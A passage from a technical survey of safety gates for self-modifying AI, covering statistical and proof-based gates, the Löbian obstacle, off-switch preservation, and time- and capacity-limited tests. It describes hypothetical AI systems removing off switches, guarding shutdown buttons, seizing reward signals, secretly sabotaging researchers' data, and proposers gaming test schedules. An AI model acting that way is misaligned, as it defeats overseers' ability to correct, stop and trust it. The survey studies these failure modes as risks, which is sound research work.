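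Scrivens also tried eighteen classifier gates on a 240-parameter neural network that steered a simulated robot around three obstacles. All eighteen failed the two conditions, including a network that had classified all its training examples correctly. These failures give the theorem less support than they appear to, because most of the classifiers ran at a fixed threshold, which gives a constant error rate and fails the first condition by definition. They also judged the controller from its parameters or summaries of them, not from the robot's behavior.

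### What a verifier gate checks

Scrivens's verifier starts from a system that has already passed a safety check with room to spare. In the robot example, the margin *m* is the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle across a fixed set of journeys. The Lipschitz constant *L* limits how far the robot's path can move for each unit of change in the parameters. If an update changes the parameters by less than *m*/*L*, the path moves by less than *m* and the robot cannot hit anything on those journeys, so the verifier only has to measure the size of the change. In one test, the margin was 0.326 and *L* was 44.57, so the verifier accepted any update within 0.0073 of the original parameters.

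The size of the proposed updates determines how many fall inside the ball, so the assumed acceptance rate of one half depends on that size. On a simulated two-jointed arm, with updates sized so that a typical one landed near the ball's edge, the verifier accepted 107 of 200. On the 240-parameter controller, the classifiers were given updates about 30 times the size of the verifier's. When Scrivens gave the verifier updates that large, it accepted none. It accepted all 500 of the smaller updates without error, but all 500 were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would also have made no errors.

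The contrast between two kinds of gate also has a logical problem, because the ball check is itself a yes-or-no rule applied to the update. The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap everywhere, which would put some unsafe updates inside the ball. None are there, so the assumption is false for the evidence that the verifier uses. The important difference between gates is whether they have information that rules out unsafe updates in some region. Two of the three conventional safety methods that Scrivens tested also accepted no unsafe updates once they could run the full simulation on each update, but a full simulation took 410 milliseconds, compared with 0.01 milliseconds for the ball check.

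A ball this small leaves little room for improvement. Optimising the controller inside it raised performance by about 3 percent. Scrivens then checked the improved controller afresh and drew a new ball around it, ten times in a row. Performance rose by about 10 percent, but in the run reported in detail the safety margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050, leaving less room for each new step. On the simulated arm, the margin grew instead. When Scrivens added obstacles to the arm's workspace, the margin fell almost to zero, and one of the five repetitions accepted six unsafe updates in 400 checks. These errors do not contradict the proof, because the chained runs used estimates of *L* and the guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

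### The tests on language models

For language models, the verifier needs a numerical definition of safety as well as a trustworthy value of *L*. Scrivens first tried GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The experiment used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so only 147,456 parameters could change. After 30 training steps, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 16.3. Scrivens counted a version as safe if its perplexity was below twice that figure.

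All 50 random changes sampled inside the ball met this standard, while 8 of the 100 sampled outside it failed. The gate's true acceptance rate was about 35 percent. Even with no failures in 50 samples, the failure rate could be as high as about 6 percent. The claim of zero false acceptances also depends on *L*, which Scrivens estimated from 100 random directions with a fivefold allowance for error. The definition of safety is a bigger problem, because a model that gives fluent instructions for making a weapon has low perplexity and would pass.

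A model with a trillion parameters would be about 8,000 times the size of GPT-2, but size is only one of the differences between GPT-2 and a frontier model. Frontier developers change the whole network, and a successor from a new training run starts nowhere near the old model's weights, so a ball around those weights does not cover it. Scrivens derived a formula for *L* that could replace the estimates, but for an architecture of about 7 billion parameters it allows roughly two training steps.

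Scrivens then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training about 1.3 million of its 7.6 billion parameters. The ball check approved 79 percent of 200 training steps. The rest went to a safety test of ten adversarial prompts, which the model passed every time. When the test used 50 prompts instead, the model failed 20 of 49 tests and was unsafe at the end of training, although the ball check had approved nearly the same share of steps, 75.5 percent. The ball check can extend a safety standard from one version of the model to a nearby one, but it cannot correct for anything the standard omits.

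### Spending an error budget over a whole run

The Statistical Gödel Machine puts bounded risk into practice without the ball. Its namesake, the Gödel machine, is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, replace the proof with a statistical test and give the entire run one error budget, such as a 5 percent chance of ever accepting an update that fails to improve the system. The procedure goes like this:

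1. A proposer suggests a change, and a few cheap trials screen out the unpromising ones.
2. For a promising change, the gate opens a confirmation. It freezes the old and new versions and compares them in fresh paired trials, so that luck in the screening does not count.
3. The *k*-th confirmation gets a share of the budget, for example 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)). These shares add up to 0.05 however long the run lasts, and a failed confirmation does not get its share back.
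4. A running score starts at 1, rises whenever the new version wins a trial and falls whenever it loses. If the change is no improvement, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/*s* is at most *s*. The gate therefore sets *s* to the confirmation's share of the budget and accepts the change if the score gets that high. The first confirmation needs a score of 40 and the tenth needs 2,200.
5. An accepted change becomes part of the version that later proposals have to beat.

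The guarantee covers improvement on the developer's chosen score, not safety.

In the original experiments, the gate accepted one of ten proposed changes to the training of an image classifier on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, after 30 paired runs in which accuracy rose from 56.05 to 61.56 percent. On ImageNet-100, a larger set of images, one change seemed to add 2.9 percentage points in screening but lost 4 points in longer confirmation runs, so the gate rejected it. In a revision from September 2026, Wu and colleagues withdraw some of their earlier successes, including a gain on the smaller CIFAR-10 benchmark that they no longer count as certified because the lower limit on the gain is below zero. The revision also includes a test on numerical integration. At one accuracy setting, 76.5 percent of runs adopted a harmful change when screening was the only check, and none did when confirmation was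 added.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each of several settings and report how many improvements the gate missed. When the largest available gains were 0.25 on their scale, the gate accepted an average of 5.0 improvements per run and missed 12.7. When the largest gains were 0.10, it accepted 0.3 and missed 17.4. The lifetime budget was not the main cause, since even a gate with a 5 percent error allowance on every test accepted only 1.3 of the smaller gains per run. Screening rejected about 61 percent of the proposals with a gain of 0.10 before confirmation, and each confirmation stopped after 512 observations.

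The budget matters more as the run goes on. For a gain of 0.10, the chance that a confirmation succeeds falls from 23.6 percent at the first to 4.6 percent at the tenth and 1.0 percent at the fortieth. A better test with 512 observations could raise the last figure to at most 4.0 percent. Scrivens's formula gives the same limit, because 512 observations amount to a separation of about 2.26, and at that separation the best classifier accepts 4 percent of such improvements with the fortieth share of the budget. The Statistical Gödel Machine is a classifier gate, so this limit applies to it too.

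Wu and colleagues even prove their own version of the impossibility result. If the evidence from each attempt can favour an improvement by no more than a fixed factor *C*, the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is at most *C* times the error budget. This limit also holds for slowly falling schedules, so Scrivens's exception disappears when evidence is bounded. But the limit can be very large. For 512 yes-or-no observations, *C* is 2 to the power of 512, a number with 155 digits, and Wu and colleagues say that the limit cannot be used to predict when a real system would stop.

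### The price of continuing

Neither impossibility result applies if the gate can gather more evidence as its standards rise, and the extra amount is modest. By the normal approximation, a gate needs about 1,600 observations to have an even chance of accepting a gain of 0.10 at the fortieth confirmation, and about 5,500 at the millionth. Shrinking gains raise the requirement more, because halving the gain quadruples the observations needed to detect it. A system that has already made its easy improvements may have only small ones left.

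Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, find a similar limit for agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. Their gate also has one error budget for the whole run. It accepts a change only if the gain on tasks the agent was failing exceeds the largest loss the change might cause on other tasks plus the measurement error. Suppose an agent fails 10 percent of its tasks, the gate tolerates an average change of 5 percentage points on the rest, and the measurement error is 3 points. Once the agent's average score reaches 92.5 percent, no change can pass. Measuring each candidate change's actual losses raises this ceiling, but the remaining gains still take more and more testing to confirm.

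All these calculations assume that the evidence comes from outside the system, but a self-improving agent may write its own tests and generate its own data. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) points out that the standard guarantees then no longer apply, although their conclusions may still hold. Sengupta adapted the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate for coding agents and tested the wider system on 52 software problems. With one strong model, the system solved four more problems than a control version, and with another it solved five more, but Sengupta had left the gate out of those runs because it took too long.

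## Self-modification allowed only with a proof

Errors accumulate when statistical tests judge many updates, but a verifier gate could judge a million without using any risk budget, provided that its axioms are true and its proof checker has no bugs. Checking a proof also takes much less ability than finding one, because a short program can check it line by line. An overseer could therefore approve an update that no person understands, as long as people understand the statement being proved. A proposer would gain little by studying the gate, since knowing how the checker works doesn't help it prove a false statement from true axioms.

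These advantages make a verifier gate the best available answer to the dilemma between restraint and improvement. The theorems of Moser and colleagues don't rule it out, because the gate is allowed to reject good updates. The hard part is obtaining the proofs, especially for a successor that will itself approve later updates.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it, the design has four parts:

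1. The starting program contains an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the rules of probability, the goal and the starting program itself. This self-description is not circular, just as it is not circular for a program to print its own code.
2. The utility function *u* defines the goal. Typically it is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. Searching for proofs uses up part of that life, so *u* takes the cost of the search into account.
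3. The proof searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. They can add a line only by calling up an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines or recording an observation of the machine's own state, so no invalid step can get in. The searcher works in phases and doubles each program's time limit from one phase to the next. A program with a prior probability of 1/8 gets 128 steps in the tenth phase and 256 in the eleventh.
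4. The switching rule applies when the searcher proves a "target theorem", which has the form *u*(switch to the new code at time *t*) > *u*(keep the present code at time *t*). If time *t* has not yet passed, the machine waits for it and then hands control to the new code.

Schmidhuber gives a simple example in which the initial problem solver needs a long set-up phase before it acts, while the environment gives a reward for every press of a lever. With a few axioms about the lever, the searcher can quickly prove that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing.

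Keeping the present code includes continuing the search, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. Making a rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for another one, a property Schmidhuber calls global optimality. The proof must also account for later rewrites by the new code, because they affect the utility of switching.

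All of this depends on the axioms. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that they are consistent, and for the result to hold on a real computer, they must also describe that computer correctly. If the axioms leave out the fact that memory chips occasionally flip a bit, the machine may correctly derive that a rewrite is useful and then crash after installing it. "Useful" also means only that the rewrite leads to a higher value of *u*. A safeguard that is not included in *u* has no protection, and if deleting it saves time, the machine may be able to prove that the deletion is useful.

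The machine must also miss some real improvements. Gödel proved that any consistent theory with a checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and these can include statements that a particular rewrite is useful. Limits on time and memory rule out more improvements. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much with it either, but engineers routinely adopt improvements based on test results. He answers the objection from Rice's theorem better, pointing out that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited life deals with only a limited number of events.

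*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that practical self-improving systems have replaced proofs with statistical approximations, even when they keep Gödel's name. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code but relies on outside benchmarks to test whether a rewrite helped. The Statistical Gödel Machine uses repeated trials.

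### Why a system cannot simply trust its successor

The most serious theoretical problem for verified self-modification arises when the successor also acts on proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, a pattern that repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward way to formalise such agents runs into what they call the Löbian obstacle.

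Suppose a system *M* takes an action only if it can prove in a theory *T* that the action is safe. *M* designs a faster successor, *M*′, that follows the same rule with the same theory. *M* cannot predict every action of *M*′, but it does know that *M*′ will take an action *b* only if *T* proves "*b* is safe". To approve *M*′, it has to get from "*T* proves that *b* is safe" to "*b* is safe", and it has to do so for every *b* in advance. The step looks harmless because *M* already acts on proofs in *T*. But it runs up against a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which applies to any such theory with enough arithmetic:

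If *T* proves "if *T* proves *A*, then *A*", then *T* proves *A*.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lays out a proof that runs, in words, as follows:

1. Suppose that *T* proves "if *T* proves *A*, then *A*".
2. Take a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *A*". Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves provides one.
3. If *T* proves *L*, then *T* also proves that it does, since checking a proof is mechanical. From these two facts *T* can derive *A*. The whole of this argument can be carried out inside *T*, so *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *A*".
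4. Together with step 1, this gives a proof in *T* of "if *T* proves *L*, then *A*".
5. That statement is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L*.
6. *T* therefore also proves that it proves *L*, and by step 4 it proves *A*.

Now let *A* be "cutting off the hospital's power is safe". If *T* could prove in general that its own safety proofs are reliable, it would prove that if *T* proves *A*, then *A* is true. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove *A*. The same argument applies to every other action, so the gate would accept anything. If *T* could prove that all its proofs are reliable, it would even prove that 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore cannot provide the general trust in its own proofs that *M* needs.

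*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the same theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved a sentence the machine is allowed to act on, the machine cannot act on the report alone. It has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows how the check will turn out. A successor that thinks a thousand times faster would be of limited use if the machine had to check its proofs this way.

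*M* can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let *T*₁ be a theory *T*₀ plus the axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. A system that reasons in *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in *T*₉₈. Each successor can prove less than the system that approved it, though it may be faster. After a hundred generations, the system reasons in *T*₀ and cannot approve a successor that also relies on *T*₀.

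The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But finding later rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are good, and the machine would have to rely on its own future proofs to show this in general. The design remains sound, but the machine may approve far fewer changes to its proof searcher than the design seems to allow.

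Developers could more simply require a proof that the successor will keep the rule, meaning that it will never act without a proof in *T* and will impose the same requirement on its own successors. This is a fact about how the successor's code works, so *T* can prove it without proving its own reliability. Developers who are confident on other grounds that *T* proves only true statements can then conclude that every generation is safe, although Löb's theorem prevents the system itself from drawing that conclusion. This approach requires *T* to stay fixed permanently. It also doesn't suit a system that chooses updates by their expected results, as the Gödel machine does, because such a system would still need to prove that a rule-keeping successor is worth having.

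### Ways round the obstacle

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, made this one of its main topics. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announces a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call the general problem "Vingean reflection", meaning reliable reasoning about future versions that are more intelligent than the reasoner. If a system could predict its successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about them abstractly. Fallenstein and Soares use agents that rely on proofs as the best available model of such reasoning, though they do not expect real systems to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Their paper therefore describes a problem that any self-improving system would face, but its results cover only idealised systems.

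Relaxing the standard of trust carelessly can be worse than leaving the obstacle in place. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a "procrastination paradox", in which faulty reasoning allows an agent to put off an important task forever. For example, suppose a system has to press a button once, on any day. On Monday it proves that Tuesday's version will either press the button or make sure that a later version does, so it leaves the job to Tuesday's version. The same reasoning applies on Tuesday and every day after, so the button is never pressed, even though every version was sure that it would be.

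Another approach replaces proof with probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents a method by Paul Christiano in which a system assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. The system can know these probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly, which avoids the paradox. Logical induction, a later method, refines such probabilities as a system does more computation, and the system learns to trust its own future estimates. But the guarantees hold in the long run and don't establish how reliable the estimates are when a developer has to decide on an update.

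*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. It adds basic results, which Armstrong had not provided, on when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. However, probabilistic reasoning brings back the accumulating errors that proofs were meant to remove, so a system's confidence in its successors would have to rise from one generation to the next.

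Weaver's solution still requires proofs but changes what they must establish. It calls a sentence "assertible" if a perfect rational justification for it exists. Weaver's system can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible, so a machine that may act on "*A* is assertible" as well as on *A* can rely on its assistant's report without rechecking the proof. Weaver also proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible. But the system has no general rule for inferring *A* from "*A* is assertible". For statements about assertibility, it also omits the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. The machine can therefore act on its successor's conclusions but cannot in general derive them as truths, and its safety still depends on the soundness of a theory that it cannot fully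 verify.

Ahrenbach looks for logics of knowledge and belief that remain consistent despite Löb's theorem. The theorem follows from four conditions: the language can express self-referential sentences; an agent that knows P and knows that P implies Q also knows Q; the agent knows every theorem; and whatever the agent knows, it knows that it knows. A logic that meets these conditions becomes contradictory if it also treats knowledge as always true or belief as always consistent. Several standard logics fail in this way, including S5, the most common logic of knowledge, and KD45, the most common logic of belief. Ahrenbach proposes two alternatives with relaxed axioms.

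The last of the four conditions is the easiest to give up, since people often know things without knowing that they know them. A machine that acts on formal proofs can't give it up, because any ordinary theory of arithmetic that proves a statement can also prove that the statement is provable in that theory. Löb-safe logics may be good models of a reasoner's beliefs, but a developer who wants a proof-based gate would still have to work out what such a reasoner counts as a proof.

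### What a proof would have to cover

Even without the obstacle, somebody would have to supply true axioms and state the right theorem. The hardware is the easiest part to describe. One of Schmidhuber's axioms describes how a processor moves on to the next instruction unless it has to jump elsewhere, and engineers could describe the rest of a chip in the same way. They could also write down a model's weights exactly, but the proof would have to connect those weights to the model's actions, and a list of a trillion numbers reveals little about how the model will behave. Zhang and colleagues add that to improve itself entirely on its own, a system needs an adequate description of its own workings, and they find no evidence that current language models have full access to one.

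The environment is much harder to describe. Schmidhuber's design permits very broad axioms, such as that the environment follows some computable probability distribution. A broad axiom is more likely to be true, but less can be proved from it. Adding a narrower axiom, such as that users never try to deceive the system, would make the proofs shorter, but that axiom is false.

Hibbard (2015) explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* why the problem grows with capability. Engineers mostly design a self-driving car's model of roads, signs and cyclists, so they can specify a cautious response to each situation. Hibbard contrasts the car with an imagined AI system that talks to everyone through personal devices and learns a detailed model of human society. No person could understand that model or write axioms for it, so the company's chief executive gives up and tells the system to maximise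 profits. A perfect verifier gate would then approve every update that provably raises profits, regardless of its other effects.

A proof cannot show that the goal was the right one. Hibbard considers ethical properties of AI systems difficult to prove and suggests estimating and minimizing the probability of failure. That would make the gate statistical again. It is more realistic to prove narrower properties, such as that a program never writes to a certain part of memory.

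### Whether a successor keeps the goal and the off switch

If people got the goal right, they would want every successor to keep it. Whether a system has a reason to keep its goal depends on how it judges the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows this by comparing three kinds of agent. Suppose a cleaning robot can replace its goal with one that gives every outcome the highest possible score. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have then, so it replaces its goal and no longer has a reason to clean. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present goal but overlooks how changing that goal would affect its later behaviour. It therefore assigns the same value to changing its goal and keeping it, and may do either.

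The remaining kind of agent judges by its present goal and also predicts what its changed self would do. A cleaning robot of this kind has a reason to keep its goal, because its changed self would stop cleaning. The Gödel machine is also of this kind, because its target theorem uses the present *u* to compare the future with and without the rewrite. But if *u* is a sum of reward signals, the machine can preserve its goal and still rewrite itself to seize control of the signals. An agent of this kind would also protect a mistaken goal from people who try to correct it.

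An off switch illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a system's goal is to finish as much work as possible, and its code makes it stop when someone presses a button. A successor without that code would finish more work, so the system's goal favors removing it. Making stopping part of the goal can create another problem. If stopping scores higher than working, the system has a reason to press the button itself, and if it scores lower, the system has a reason to keep people away from the button.

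A developer could try to make a button press and no press worth exactly the same to the system by crediting it, whenever someone presses the button, with the work it could have expected to finish otherwise. The system would then have no reason to press the button or guard it, but it would also have no reason to build it into a successor. Suppose a successor that checks for the button can expect to finish 100 units of work if nobody presses it, and a successor without the check can expect to finish 101. With the compensation, the first is worth 100 and the second 101, whether or not anyone presses the button. The system should therefore build the second one, which ignores the button.

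The off switch therefore needs its own protection. The gate could refuse any update without a proof that the successor obeys the off switch and passes the same requirement on to its successors. Like the rule about proofs in *T*, this requirement concerns how the code works, and proving that the successor meets it does not require the system to trust the successor's reasoning. The proof needs an exact definition of "obeys", which is fairly easy to give for a single program on a single computer but much harder for a system that can start other programs elsewhere.

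### Whether an AI system would build a successor it cannot verify

So far, this section has assumed that the system will make any update the gate allows. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that it might refuse, because a more capable successor with different goals threatens the system that builds it for the same reasons that such a successor would threaten people. Words like "want" and "fear" are shorthand here for how a goal-directed system would act.

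Salib imagines a system that was trained to make paper clips but came to value bending metal, which had usually earned it reward. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. It makes more clips, but it competes with the first system for the same metal. Copying the reward function does not prevent this, because what a system learns to value can differ from what its training rewarded. In one experiment Salib cites, an AI system was rewarded for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

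Whether a system holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib considers all six orders:

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the system does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves at first, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without pausing | High |
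| See the risk, improve, align | Pauses from the start | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Pauses from the start | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because recognizing the risk is the easiest step and solving alignment is the hardest. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

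One objection is that many improvements carry little risk to a system's goals, such as moving to faster processors, using better search tools, or making copies that delete themselves after finishing a task. Salib answers that even a large gain in speed might change a system's priorities, and that a copy whose goal refers to itself becomes a competitor. These are reasons for caution, but they don't show that every modest step is not worth the risk. A system could take the safest steps first and use the added ability to work on verifying the riskier ones.

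A system may also have more to lose by waiting. Salib points out that people tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive. If a system expects its developers to replace it next month, a successor that shares most of its goals may be better than one the developers design without it, by the system's own standard.

The most important limitation is that AI systems don't control the process. Salib's argument concerns systems that pursue their own goals and explicitly excludes narrow tools that people use to improve AI. At Anthropic and OpenAI, models already contribute to the research that produces their successors, while people set the direction. In 2024 GPT-4 could explain why a more capable successor might threaten an AI system, and progress has not levelled off since. Developers therefore cannot count on the pause, although this doesn't refute a prediction about what would happen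 if AI systems controlled the process.

Such reluctance would not amount to containment, because it depends on the system's own aims. Salib suggests that AI systems might even protect people by secretly spoiling researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. An overseer could hardly tell this from any other sabotage. The reluctance would also end once the system learned to verify its successors. A system with the wrong goal could then improve itself as far as its abilities allowed, proving at every step that its goal had stayed the same.

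## Self-modification within fixed limits

Developers who cannot obtain proofs about a successor can use a weaker safeguard: they can set limits in advance and let the system improve itself within them. They can limit how long a test runs, how many updates the gate evaluates, how complex a model may become, or which parts of the system an update can change.

This approach avoids the dilemma between restraint and understanding, because an overseer who cannot follow an update can still time a test, count proposals and refuse changes to a protected file. The limits may also leave plenty of room for improvement, as Lu (2026) shows in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* with a small program-repair experiment. Each program combines eight yes-or-no inputs through seven gates, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR. If the repair agent may change only the four gates nearest the inputs,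 it can produce 3⁴ = 81 different programs. If it may change all seven, it can produce 3⁷ = 2,187. With all seven gates open, a search that tried candidates in order needed 1,094 checks on average to find the right program, while a search that used each failed check to rule out other candidates needed about 10. Switching to the second method would cut the number of checks about a hundredfold without adding any programs to the 2,187 the agent can produce.

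The experiment used hand-written search procedures and no neural network, so it illustrates the principle but does not show how far a language model could improve under similar restrictions.

### Exhaustive checking under a time limit

Moser and colleagues show how to recover most of what their impossibility theorems rule out. Their Theorem 3 sets three limits. A program's answer counts only if it arrives within *T* steps, the gate considers at most *B* proposals, and the proposer has a fixed time to write each one. The gate then works as follows:

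1. It runs the current program for up to *T* steps and records the score.
2. It waits for the next proposal and skips it if the proposer runs out of time.
3. It runs the proposal for up to *T* steps and records that score.
4. If the proposal scores higher than the current program, the gate accepts it and stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2.
5. After *B* proposals without a success, it reports that it found no improvement.

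Every step has a time limit, so the procedure always finishes. It is sound because it accepts only a program that has just beaten the current one. It also finds an improvement whenever the proposer delivers one on time, because it tries every proposal until one succeeds. Both guarantees apply only to improvement as measured by the limited test. The limits can vary, so a gate could allow more time for a larger system, as long as it can calculate the limit beforehand.

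The candidate that defeated the earlier gates contained a copy of the gate and did the opposite of its verdict. Here the candidate would have to run the gate and answer within *T* steps. But the gate spends up to *T* steps on each proposal and additional steps on the current program, so running it takes more than *T* steps. The candidate runs out of time and scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it. Guessing the verdict also fails, because if the candidate guesses "accept" and therefore gives a wrong answer, the gate detects the wrong answer and rejects the candidate.

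The gate still makes an error on the true score when it rejects the self-referential candidate. If left running, the candidate would eventually finish simulating the gate and give the right answer. The gate has therefore missed a real improvement, though its test was not designed to detect it.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that act in an environment, provided the actions, observations and number of steps are finite, each step has a computing limit, and all probabilities and rewards are computable fractions. The gate then has to sum over every possible sequence of events. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there could be 10²⁰ sequences. A developer would have to test a sample instead, which reintroduces the statistical errors that exhaustive checking had removed.

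### A rising score and a worsening system

The main objection to Theorem 3 is Proposition 2 in the same paper. It describes a series of updates that all pass a sound and complete gate for the limited test, while the system gets worse at every step.

Suppose there are ten tasks. The original program solves all of them but takes slightly too long on each, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. The first update makes the program solve one task immediately and fail another completely. Each later update makes the same trade with two more tasks:

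| Accepted updates | Right and in time | Right but too late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate cannot detect the loss of answers that would have arrived after its time limit. Nothing in this series refers to itself or is designed to fool the gate.

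The example proves only that such drift is possible. Few developers would keep a time limit under which a perfect program scores zero, and some users might prefer five prompt answers to ten late ones. The drift is also limited, because any task solved in time counts towards both scores, so the true score can never fall below the measured one. After the fifth update the two scores are equal, and another accepted update would have to raise the true score to at least 6.

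The problem is worse for containment than the example suggests, because passing more one-hour safety tests does not guarantee any minimum level of safety over a week. A correct answer produced within an hour remains correct, but an agent that does no harm in its first hour may still do some in its second.

Moser and colleagues propose keeping the routine tests short and occasionally running a longer one. In the example, a time limit a little over twice as long would reveal the slow answers, and the score would fall from 10 to 5. A developer who ran the long test only after the fifth update would then have to decide how many of the five to reverse.

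It is still unknown how fast drift can grow when the proposer adapts to the schedule of long tests. Running these tests at random times would make the schedule harder to exploit, but their length would still be limited. Proposition 2 applies to long time limits as well as short ones, so a proposer could sacrifice behaviour that even the longest test does not reach.

Long tests also take a lot of resources, so developers have to choose where to use them. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) proposes a rule that concentrates resource-intensive, realistic tests on uncertainties that could change which update gets selected. In simulations that included reactive driving, this sometimes reduced the loss from choosing the wrong update. The rule makes better use of limited testing resources, but stopping a proposer that has learned what the tests leave out is a different problem.

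### A cap on the models a system can reach

A time limit restricts the tests but not what the system can become. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a limit on how the system can change, based on the theory of when a learner can generalise from examples.

The VC dimension of a family of models measures its capacity as the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose a system sorts points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree 9 have a capacity of 10, so they can fit any labels on ten points, including random ones. A perfect fit to those ten points is therefore no evidence that the system has learned anything. If the system may raise the degree whenever this improves the fit, each change looks like progress, but the system's capacity can grow without limit.

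Their Theorem 1 considers the family of all models that the system could reach through its own updates. Learning stays reliable if and only if this family has finite capacity. "Reliable" here means that some fixed number of examples is enough to get as close as required to the best model in the family, with as high a probability as required, wherever the data comes from. Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough. If a system holds one fixed model at a time, each version has a capacity of 0, but if the system can switch to any model at all, the family has infinite capacity.

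Learning can still succeed without this guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise far better than worst-case theory predicts. They are concerned that a system that keeps choosing larger families for itself can no longer rely on the theory if it stops generalising well.

To keep the guarantee, they propose a "Two-Gate" rule that accepts an update only if it meets both of these conditions:

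- validation margin: the new model's error on separate validation data is lower than the old model's by at least 2ε + τ;
- capacity cap: the new family of models lies inside a fixed larger family with a capacity of at most *K*.

With high probability, every model in the fixed family has a measured error within ε of its true error. The measured error could be too low by ε for the new model and too high by ε for the old one, but subtracting 2ε from the measured improvement still leaves a true improvement of at least τ.

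Because ε covers the whole family at once, the gate can use the same validation data for any number of updates without accumulating risk. In the Statistical Gödel Machine, by contrast, each confirmation uses up part of a lifetime error budget. Reusing test data without such protection can lead to false promotions. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites experiments by Sun and colleagues in which up to 20.7 percent of promotions under existing evaluation frameworks were false. A framework designed for repeated use of the same test reduced that share to zero.

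The Two-Gate rule limits progress instead. If the initial error is 30 percent, the best model in the family has an error of 10 percent and τ is one percentage point, the system can make at most 20 accepted updates. The real number may be much lower, because each update must also reduce the measured error by a further 2ε. Apart from a constant factor, ε is about the square root of the ratio of *K* to the number of validation examples. With a capacity of 1,000 and a million examples, ε is about 3.2 points, so each update has to reduce the measured error by about 7.3 points. A system that starts at 30 percent could do that at most four times. For a family with a capacity of a billion, a developer would need a trillion validation examples to get the same ε.

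The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The training and validation examples are independent draws from one unchanging source.
- The developer fixes the larger family, the cap and the margin before looking at the validation data.
- Within each family, the learner finds the model that fits the training data best, or nearly so.
- The cap applies to everything that the system's changes can produce in combination.
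- The gate stays fixed, or every permitted change to it preserves the cap.

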